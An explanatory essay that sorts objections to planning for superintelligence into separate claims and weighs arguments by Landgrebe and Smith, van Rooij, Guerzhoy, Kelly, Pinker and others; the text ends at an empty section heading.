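# Claims that superintelligence is impossible or too distant to plan for

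## The two objections and the claims they rest on

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in practically every intellectual field. No such system exists. Some researchers have expected one since the 1960s, and some campaigners now want governments to prepare for it or forbid it. Both groups often hear two objections. One is that the human brain is too hard to replicate, so machines will never match it, let alone surpass it. The other is that such machines are decades away, so preparing for them can wait.

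Both objections lead to the advice not to plan for superintelligence. Each combines two claims that need separate evidence, and many people accept one but reject the other.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though some definitions are stricter than others. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), written for the computer company IBM, defines it as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and says academics have not agreed on what would qualify. A system that does most office work but fails at a few things people find easy would meet a loose definition but not a strict one, so two forecasters could predict AGI years apart even if they agreed on what AI systems would be able to do and when.

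High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter term, which the research project AI Impacts uses in its surveys of AI researchers. It means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because of the cost condition, a machine that equals a good lawyer but costs more to run is not HLMI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Most later authors borrow or adapt this definition. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and how it would be built; it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a culture of living brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because,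 although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and in many fields they perform much worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Because the definition doesn't specify how a superintelligence must be built, proving that one method must fail would not prove that superintelligence is impossible.

One such method is whole brain emulation, which means running a model of a particular brain, copied neuron by neuron accurately enough to behave as the original would. This is the most literal of several senses of "replicating the brain". The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* says a full understanding of the brain is a very long way off, but programmers might learn enough of its basic computational principles to use them without getting the biological details right. Using a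 few principles in this way would replicate very little of the brain.

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, and it should be expressed as probabilities over a range of dates. Someone who says "decades away" may mean that the milestone can't arrive sooner, or only that their median estimate is in the 2050s. In the second case, they can consistently give it a one-in-ten chance of arriving in the next few years.

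### Why human level might not be the stopping point

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect machines to surpass the human level. He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

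The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that people now often use "singularity" for this explosion, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead uses the word for a merging of humans with machines. That is a separate idea, and dismissing it does not affect Good's argument. A more recent name for the process Good described is recursive self-improvement.

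In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reports that a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2009 was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion. The argument for one depends on someone first building a machine that can design machines better than people do, and it includes no date for that machine and no explanation of how to build it. Good's view of how to build it was close to that of some of today's sceptics, since he thought designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry.

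### Four claims

Taken apart, the two objections contain these claims:

1. Impossibility: no machine can match human intelligence.
2. Replication: a machine could match it only by replicating the brain, and that is too hard.
3. Distance: a machine can match it, but the date is decades away.
4. Waiting: what is decades away needs no attention now.

Any one of the four claims could be true while the other three are false, and the table describes such a world for each. In every row but the last, the waiting claim is false, so distant dangers deserve early work in those worlds.

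| Claim | A world where only this claim is true | Enough for "do not plan"? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | Some part of human thought is beyond any machine, so even a perfect working model of a brain would fall short | Yes, for someone nearly certain of it |
| Replication | A copied brain would think, no other design would, and engineers will never manage the copy | Yes, if "too hard" means never |
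| Distance | Engineers succeed in the 2060s, by a method that owes little to biology | No |
| Waiting | Distant problems can safely wait, but this one is five years off | No |

"Too hard" in the replication claim is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody will ever copy a brain, which has the same practical consequences as impossibility. It could also mean that nobody will copy one this century, which is an argument for distance and supports the conclusion "do not plan" only when combined with the waiting claim.

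The objection from distance depends on two claims, that the machines are decades away and that planning for distant machines can wait. The two are less likely to be true together than either is alone. Someone who is 80% sure of the first and 70% sure of the second should be only 56% sure of both, if the two judgements are independent. Sceptics sometimes say that superintelligence will never happen, and that if it does, it will not be for fifty years. Offering distance as a fallback is reasonable, even though impossibility and distance cannot both be true. But a fifty-year delay justifies doing nothing only if planning can wait, and sceptics usually don't argue for that claim.

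The objection in the first row also depends implicitly on high confidence. Someone who is, say, 90% sure that human-level machines are impossible still accepts a one-in-ten chance that they are possible, and so has to consider when they might arrive and how to prepare, like everyone else.

All four claims concern machines that match people. A fifth doubt, raised by the psychologist Steven Pinker among others, is whether anything could be vastly more intelligent than a human. Someone could accept that AGI will arrive within ten years and still have this doubt.

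### Who holds which claim

Fewer people believe superintelligence is impossible than the popular debate suggests. The clearest examples are Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that no one can engineer human intelligence in a machine. Erik Larson, a computer scientist, comes close to this view in Mind Matters News' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won’t Happen* (2024), where he objects that futurists' predictions wrongly assume the brain is like a machine. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of such objections, report a second argument from Larson: researchers have pursued practical applications and neglected the hard work that AGI would require, so no clear path to it exists at present. This criticism of current research might support a late date for AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI is unreachable.

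The computer scientist Cal Newport makes an even narrower claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He maintains that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, are not able to create superintelligence. His claim is only about these two companies, though his title sounds like a claim that superintelligence is impossible. He could be right even if another company succeeded with a different method.

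The best-known statement of the replication worry is "The Singularity Isn't Near", which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen wrote with Mark Greaves for *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises the argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045, the year in Kurzweil's forecast, would require science to accelerate massively. In a passage quoted in economist Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves say they do not expect this because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They consider the brain an extreme case because evolution has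 shaped it in detail over millions of years.

This differs slightly from the pure replication claim, because the authors allow that a machine could be built from scratch. Their conclusion requires every route to be slow, but the complexity of the brain counts against only some of them. Lincoln Cannon (2011) raised a different objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He argued that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so even duplicating a brain need not wait for a theory of it. Whether scanning is anywhere near good enough is a question for neuroscience, but Cannon is right that copying and understanding are logically separate tasks.

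Allen and Greaves also make the distance claim, but they explicitly reject impossibility. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that a singularity of this kind "might one day occur", but they thought it would take a very long time. This combination is common. Gary Marcus, one of the most persistent critics of the industry's promises, wrote *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* in 2026 as a reply to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. He calls the idea that AI has already surpassed every human expert laughable, but he accepts that superintelligence may come someday, "most likely not this decade". He also warns that it could be out of human control unless work on AI safety improves radically. He therefore rejects both the impossibility claim and the waiting claim. His distance claim is also weaker than "decades away", since it allows for a date in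 the 2030s.

The computer scientist Michael Littman makes a representative case for waiting. In a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he compared designing specific safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is more famous. Littman had no objection to raising awareness and scoping out the possibilities. He wanted to hold off on specific mechanisms because we don't know what AGI would look like, which is a separate question from when it will arrive. His objection would apply to a machine five years away if nobody had yet thought of its design, but not to one fifty years away whose design was well understood.

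Yampolskiy separates these reasons in his taxonomy of objections to AI risk. He puts "Too Far" under priorities, "Superintelligence is Impossible" under technical objections, and "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" under a separate heading about safety research. He takes a side in the dispute and likens some of his opponents to climate change deniers, but his categories are useful to readers on either side.

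### An exchange in Persuasion

A 2026 debate shows how an objection to "panic" over superintelligence can easily be mistaken for one of these claims. Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive of the nonprofit Control AI, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* for prohibiting AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. He made the case for an international treaty in the magazine *Persuasion*. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford University, answered him there in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*.

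Kaplan rejects three assumptions that he finds in arguments like Miotti's: that intelligence can be measured and compared between people and machines, that AI systems could improve themselves without limit, and that they would come to have goals of their own. He thinks intelligence is a subjective judgement, closer to beauty or virtue, and he considers gradual self-improvement entirely feasible. He therefore thinks a ban would have no clear object, because no test separates a superintelligent system from the ones people use today.

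Kaplan opposes planning for *superintelligence*, a notion he believes is confused. This objection is not a claim that machines cannot do what people do, or that they will take decades to get there. He also does not advise waiting. He wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, and he wants rules on what people may do with them.

The objection about measurement has some force against anyone who treats intelligence as a single number, but Bostrom's definition does not require one. A system meets it by doing much better than the best people in field after field, and Kaplan grants that machines are proficient at particular tasks. His argument about limits also has a gap. He gives the example of a web browser that could be improved to fetch a page in ten seconds, then in one second, then in a tenth, but never before the user asks for it. This shows only that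 a limit exists. The limit on intelligence could be far above anything a human can do, as the browser's limit is.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

The claim that superintelligence is impossible requires a theoretical argument that some part of human thought is beyond any machine, whatever its design. Slow progress could never establish the claim, because people who think superintelligence is possible but distant also expect slow progress. A single machine that did the full range of human intellectual work would refute it.

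The replication claim has two parts that call for different specialists. Neuroscientists can judge how hard it is to copy a brain, for instance from progress on the connectome, the map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, but their work can't settle whether copying is the *only* way. Evidence on that question comes from what evolution needed to produce intelligence, estimates of the brain's computing power, and what machines with designs quite unlike the brain's can already do.

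Surveys of experts, the scored record of past predictions and measured progress in AI systems all provide evidence about how far away superintelligence is. Surveys collect opinions, and the record of past predictions helps show how much to trust them. Measured progress is more direct evidence, but forecasting from it requires extrapolation, and benchmarks may leave out the abilities that prove hardest to achieve.

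These arguments cannot settle the claim that preparation can wait. Even if everyone knew that superintelligence would arrive in 2060, they could still disagree about whether to start preparing now, because that depends on how long the preparations take, what they cost, and how much useful work people can do before they know the machine's design.

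## Theoretical arguments that human intelligence cannot be engineered

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use the mathematics of complex systems to try to rule out every design for a human-level machine. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues use computational complexity theory to argue only against machines that learn from records of human behaviour. Both arguments have drawn detailed replies. People also still argue from Gödel's theorem and from tacit human skill, and these arguments take less space to test.

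### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe trained as a physician and biochemist and founded a German AI company. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. A reviewer for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length argument against imminent AI doom and chose theirs. The philosopher Simon (2023) calls the book formidable and its main argument original.

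Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, whose first edition came out in 2022, give a short version of their argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and central nervous system, in software.
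3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that lets them predict its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can build AGI.

They then extend the conclusion to the intelligence explosion. They argue that a machine designing its own successor would need people's help in the early stages, and that only an AGI could persuade people to give it. This step is weak, because engineers who already want a better machine need no persuading, but the main argument doesn't depend on it.

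Landgrebe and Smith write that engineers will never build a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, let alone a person, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

By "complex" they mean more than complicated. They contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, which follow strict rules and whose behaviour engineers can predict almost exactly. A nuclear reactor in normal operation is a logic system in this sense, and a reactor out of control is a complex one. They list seven properties of complex systems:

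- They evolve, so that their elements and the ways these interact change over time.
- The interactions depend on which elements are involved, unlike gravity, which acts on every mass by the same rule.
- Several physical forces act at once, and nobody can model their combined effect exactly.
- They are non-ergodic, which means that averaging over time or over many cases throws away information that a prediction would need.
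- They are driven: energy flows through them, so they don't settle into equilibrium.
- Their behaviour depends on their surroundings.
- They are chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting state soon grow into large ones.

These properties cause trouble for statistical models, including neural networks. Such models learn regularities from a sample and work well if new cases resemble it. If a system keeps changing and depends on its context, there may be no representative sample. Landgrebe and Smith's main example is human conversation, which they think nobody could sample representatively. They are no more hopeful about describing such systems with equations. Turbulence is among the simplest complex systems, and two 1941 papers by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov raised hopes of understanding it mathematically, but researchers later gave up those hopes.

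In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep their core argument that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They now apply this argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and add a chapter on the limits of physics.

### Testing the premises

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, wrote the most useful reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques. He finds in premise 4 both a modest claim, that mathematicians know of no adequate way to model complex systems, and a strong claim, that no such way can exist.

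Landgrebe and Smith explicitly make the strong claim that their argument needs. They distinguish three kinds of impossibility: what is beyond present technology, what would break the laws of physics, and what mathematics rules out a priori. They say they mainly mean the last. One of their examples is the halting problem. Alan Turing supposed that a program could work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and he derived a contradiction, which proved that no such program can exist. As Rapaport points out, Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about brains. They review the existing methods, find them inadequate, and cite eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary advance would never come. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about the problems that calculus later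 solved.

He also rejects the comparison with perpetual motion. A perpetual motion machine would violate well-established physical laws. Landgrebe and Smith assume that brains obey the laws of physics, but argue that people can't use those laws to analyse something so complex.

Landgrebe described the obstacle differently in an interview with Dormehl (2022), published as *Why AI will never rule the world*. He said that if people perfectly understood how each molecule of the brain works, they could probably replicate it on a computer, but "we are unable to write down and create those equations". He blamed the structure of the human brain, which allows only limited models of nature. But the book defines mathematical impossibility as something that does *not* come from the shortcomings of human brains. If the interview is the better guide to his view, Landgrebe accepts that a good enough copy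 of a brain would be intelligent, and his real claim is the "never" version of the replication claim, that nobody will ever manage to make such a copy. The evidence for "never" is mostly that talented people have tried and failed to model such systems, which is a reason for doubt but not a proof.

Premise 3 is probably the weakest. Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". This would be a serious problem for predicting what a particular brain will do next, but it matters much less for building a machine that behaves competently. A weather model's output diverges from the actual weather after a couple of weeks, but it still describes weather that could have happened. Similarly, a machine that answers legal questions has to give good answers, but they need not be the ones a particular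 lawyer would have given. Rapaport makes the related point that there is no generic brain to emulate, and that an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability.

One of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of mathematical impossibility, the *n*-body problem, supports this reply. Mathematicians have no general formula for the paths of many bodies attracting one another, but engineers compute the paths numerically, accurately enough to land probes on other planets.

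Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are asking for a perfect model of intelligence. They say that nobody can model it at any level of exactness, not even the intelligence of a parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem without trial and error. But they list exceptions to their pessimism about biology, including models of certain features of infectious diseases and of how antibiotics act in the body. Partial models of complex systems are therefore sometimes useful. How good a partial model of intelligence would have to be is an open question, and the general properties of complex systems don't settle it.

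Landgrebe and Smith stress that an AI agent would have to cope with an environment full of complex systems. Rapaport replies that humans face the same environment and manage with partial models that ignore most of it. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that models have to leave things out, because an agent that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Human drivers, for example, don't predict traffic exactly, and a self-driving car that had fewer serious accidents would be an improvement even if nobody could prove it safe.

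The word "model" in premise 3 is also ambiguous. If it means equations that predict how an intelligent system behaves, engineers don't begin with one when they train a neural network. They choose an architecture and a training procedure, then test the result. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, since they regard every AI system as a set of such models. In that case premise 3 is true but trivial, and premise 4 becomes the claim that no network will ever perform well enough. Experiments bear on that claim, and it doesn't follow from the seven properties alone.

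Premise 2, that only an emulation of the human system would be enough, is the first half of the replication claim. If this premise is false, the argument fails even if every other premise is true.

### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), start from a more sympathetic view of computers. They consider the idea that human cognition is a form of computation useful for building theories of the mind. What they oppose is "makeism", their word for the project of building systems that mimic human intelligence.

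To show how hard that project is, they imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions that no real engineer enjoys. If the task is infeasible for her, they reason, it must be infeasible in the real world too. They call her task AI-by-Learning. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates it in full. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, each example pairing a situation with what a human did in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

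Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation of size *n*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the behaviours that are suitably human-like in that situation. The fraction |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is suitable. If 5 out of 100 behaviours are suitable, that chance is 5%, and the program has to beat it by the margin ε(*n*). The margin can shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

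The bar is deliberately low, because if nobody can feasibly do slightly better than random, nobody can feasibly produce a convincing imitation of a person.

The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, and the proof uses NP-hardness. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems have no quick method, but most computer scientists believe they have none. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take roughly 40 trillion years on a computer running a billion steps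 per second.

Mathematicians use a reduction to show that a new problem is this hard. They prove that anyone who could solve the new problem quickly could also quickly solve an old one already known to be hard. The old problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, which is hard by a result Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. The solver receives samples from a distribution over *n*-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that length does more than negligibly better than a coin flip. The solver has to say which is true.

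The reduction then goes like this:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method that solves AI-by-Learning whatever the distribution.
2. Give it samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each string of bits as a situation and its label as the right behaviour. With two possible behaviours and one right answer, random guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Run the method with the length limit set to *k*, and test the program it returns on fresh samples. Detecting a margin of ε takes about 1/ε² samples, which is a manageable number because ε can't be too small.
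4. If a perfect short program exists, then over repeated runs the method will return one that clearly beats a coin flip. If none exists, every program it returns will fail the test.
5. Ingenia can therefore tell the two cases apart quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, her learning method can't exist.

With this result, the argument against AGI has the following premises:

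1. Building a human-like system by machine learning means solving AI-by-Learning for the distribution of human behaviour.
2. A fast solution to AI-by-Learning would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution.
4. Therefore nobody can feasibly build a human-like system by machine learning.

If the argument is sound, the method behind nearly all recent progress in AI would not lead to AGI, since more data and computing power would never keep up with the growth in difficulty. Other routes might still work, because the argument is only about the difficulty of *finding* a human-like program from examples. Such a program might well exist, and someone might write it by hand or copy it from a brain. Landgrebe and Smith, by contrast, think the brain does not work like a machine at all.

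In the abstract of a talk for the Society for Mathematical Psychology, Van Rooij also calls any AI systems built in the short run "at best decoys" that give people a distorted picture of their own thinking.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, argues that *D* changes meaning between the premises. It is the distribution of human behaviour in premise 1, but in premise 2 it can be any distribution that a fast program could generate samples from. The reduction depends on the broader definition because the samples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour well might be useless on those samples, and then step 1 of the reduction would fail.

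Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the natural scenes people respond to have regularities too. Guerzhoy says the proof shows only that no fast method can learn *every* distribution of this broad kind. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples.

He supports this with a *reductio ad absurdum*. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so someone could replace "human-like behaviour" with "classifying the photographs in ImageNet", a collection of labelled images, and get a proof that no machine can feasibly learn to do that, although machines have been learning it successfully since 2012. The same substitution works for a task as simple as deciding whether an image is brighter or darker than a set level.

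The theorem concerns distributions on which beating chance is infeasible, and human writing is clearly not one of them. Setting the bar as low as beating chance was meant to make the theorem strong, but it also makes this problem easier to see. Suppose the situation is a passage of English and the behaviour is the next word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a random guess matches the writer's word about once in 50,000 tries, while a program that always guesses "the" is right about one time in twenty.

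Van Rooij and colleagues have a partial answer. Guerzhoy reports that they, and van Rooij in a social media post, stress that the proof allows only distributions that a fast program can sample from. If human cognition is computation, human behaviour presumably belongs to this class, but so do many things that are nothing like human behaviour. For example, the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly work backwards, is easy to generate but infeasible to learn. To save the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour contains problems like this, and that they matter.

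Guerzhoy considers one way to do this. People can follow algorithms, so records of their behaviour might include the inputs and outputs of arbitrarily difficult ones. He has two doubts. First, people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper for anything long. Including their written working in the data might make the learning problem much easier, but leaving it out could make the problem impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but no one would consider this a limit on intelligence. Second, the algorithms people actually carry out may mostly exist already as computer code, which could itself be in the training data.

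He also thinks that any repaired proof would have to deal with inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. No method is best on every conceivable problem, but a method can be very good for a particular one. Convolutional neural networks, which made the breakthrough on ImageNet, probably learn images easily because their design suits the structure of natural images. A summary of the theorem in Neerlandistiek (2024) similarly qualifies the result, stating that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose an architecture.

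Guerzhoy concludes only that the proof leaves open whether machines can feasibly learn human behaviour. He doesn't claim to have shown that they can, and he allows that nobody may ever find the right inductive bias for AGI.

### Would the proof rule out human learning?

Children also learn how to behave from a limited number of examples. The proof doesn't depend on whether the learner is made of silicon or neurons, so if the brain computes, the theorem should apply to it too. A child who could learn from any distribution could quickly solve an NP-hard problem. Since children do learn to talk and to get along with other people, either they don't face the worst case or they start with an advantage.

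A defender of the theorem can say that children start with a great deal of innate structure, which evolution took a very long time to produce. According to a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, AI systems can't realistically have the general capacities that humans have, because engineers create them in hours, months or years rather than millennia or eons.

This is reasonable, but it changes the argument by conceding that a learner with the right starting structure could feasibly learn human behaviour. The remaining question is how long engineers would need to find such a structure, or something else that works as well. The theorem does not apply to that question, because evolution did not work by fitting programs to records of human behaviour. An argument that the search will take a long time supports the claim that superintelligence is distant, not that it is impossible.

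### Gödel's theorem and tacit knowledge

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published an argument from mathematical logic in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931:

1. For any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic and has rules a computer could apply, there is a true sentence that the system cannot prove.
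2. A computer doing mathematics is equivalent to some such system.
3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore the human mathematician is not equivalent to any computer.

The standard objection is to premise 3. Gödel's sentence is true *if the system is consistent*, and the system can usually prove this conditional statement as well as the mathematician can. To conclude that the sentence itself is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. There's no reason to think that anyone could know this about a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a human mathematician does. Mathematicians also make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves. A machine that matched them might do so too, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit inconsistent systems in this way.

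Even if the reply failed, the argument would do little to rule out superintelligence as Nick Bostrom defined it. A machine could be far better than every living mathematician at producing proofs, and better than the best people in other fields, without being able to prove its own Gödel sentence.

The computer scientist Peter Denning bases the argument of a 2026 book on tacit knowledge, the kind of skill that people have but cannot put into words. Experienced nurses can often tell that a patient is getting worse before they can say why. In outline:

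1. Much of human competence is tacit.
2. A machine can use only knowledge that someone has encoded for it.
3. Nobody can encode what nobody can state.
4. Therefore machines will always lack much of human competence.

This argument was strong against programs whose rules people wrote by hand, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also criticised. It is much weaker against systems that learn. Nobody has written down adequate rules for recognising a dog in a photograph, but image classifiers can do it because they learn from labelled examples. Premise 3 is false for any skill that the data captures well enough for a system to learn.

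Landgrebe and Smith describe another case, AlphaGo, the program DeepMind built to play the board game Go. They say that it generated new strategies that were not in the examples its engineers supplied, and that it has no knowledge of the rules or of the strategies it uses. They mean this lack of knowledge as a limitation, but being able to do something without being able to state the rules is very close to what "tacit knowledge" means.

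Text and video record little of some skills, such as how a surgeon judges pressure through an instrument. A system trained only on text and video will probably do badly at these skills. This version of the argument is a plausible guide to which abilities will come late, but people can choose to measure more, for example by putting sensors on the instrument.

### What an impossibility proof can show

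Theorems about computation usually concern worst cases. Turing's proof means that no program can decide for *every* program whether it will stop, but software engineers routinely prove that particular programs do. The travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but researchers have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is as hard as any problem in NP, but it is easy for formulas with at most two terms in each clause. Someone who knows only that a problem belongs to a hard class doesn't know whether the cases they care about are hard.

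AGI needs to handle only the cases that people can handle. People can't solve large worst-case instances of NP-hard problems, so a machine could match human intelligence without solving them. A proof that ruled out human-level machines would have to identify something that people do reliably and show that no machine could do it, and none of these arguments does this.

Machines have since started doing some of what the arguments implied they could not. Landgrebe told Dormehl in September 2022 that when customers asked him why he didn't build chatbots, he answered "because they won't work". OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. In the first edition, Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a network whose responses would suit any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport, who thinks ChatGPT understands nothing, concedes that it arguably gives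 such responses.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that ChatGPT changes nothing, because a language model only computes a likely continuation of a text and doesn't know what it is producing. They may be right about understanding. But they define AGI as an AI that either has intelligence at least equal to a human's or can cope with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do, and the second half of that definition depends only on how well the system copes. Chatbots still cope badly with many things, and their success at conversation doesn't show that machines can do everything else. That success does count against Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning, because they expected machines to fail at conversation for the same reason they expect them to fail at general intelligence, which is that nobody can model a complex system well enough.

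## Arguments that nothing can be far more intelligent than a human

Some people accept that machines may one day match human minds but doubt that anything could be far more intelligent. They might mean only that intelligence has a limit, which nearly everyone agrees with, including the people most afraid of superintelligence, because any machine is finite and has to obey the laws of physics. Or they might mean that the limit is close to the human level. Only this claim would rule out superintelligence, and it needs its own evidence.

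Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised the second possibility in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017). A reply to him, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, quotes him as asking, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" The question is fair, because people who place the limit far above humans need evidence too.

### Whether "smarter than a human" means anything

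Kelly's main argument is that intelligence is many abilities rather than one quantity. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which hardly any person could do, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly thinks every mind, animal or artificial, is a different mixture of abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney made a similar point in 2026, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI is already far better than people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do.

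Steven Pinker holds a related view. In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct at 20%, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined but replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He objects that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to clever humans, to AI and finally to an omniscient superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist"), reports that he admits to having underestimated how capable language models would become, and that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously.

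Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. He says he needs only the ordinary comparison that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that the improvement will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, such as just below the human level. He is right to focus the dispute on where improvement will level off, but his argument doesn't show where that will be. Someone can also doubt that the methods behind GPT-6 will keep working without relying on Pinker's argument about the word "intelligence".

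Alexander also cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that appeared a few weeks before Kelly's essay. It gives seven arguments that no machine could be larger than a human. A cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though one can complain that size, like intelligence, is not a single quantity. A snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but contains hardly any matter. Such differences make words like "big" ambiguous in close cases, but not in extreme ones.

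The parody works because a cruise ship is bigger than a person in every way that matters. Intelligence can be compared in the same way, without a single scale. If a machine does better than the best human at each task that anyone cares about, the machine is ahead, and nobody has to decide how much chess is worth compared with poetry. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has this form, with "practically every field" in place of "each task". When a machine leads on some tasks and trails on others, there may be no fact about which is smarter overall. Riemer and Peter are therefore right to resist a simple ranking of today's systems against people, but this doesn't rule out a later system that is ahead on every task.

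Alexander agrees that AI is currently "spiky", but expects that if it keeps improving, it will eventually pass humans even at the things it is relatively bad at. That depends on whether its weak abilities improve too, which is an empirical question. Pinker continued the dispute in November with a longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on intelligence, rationality and the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

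### What a common factor shows

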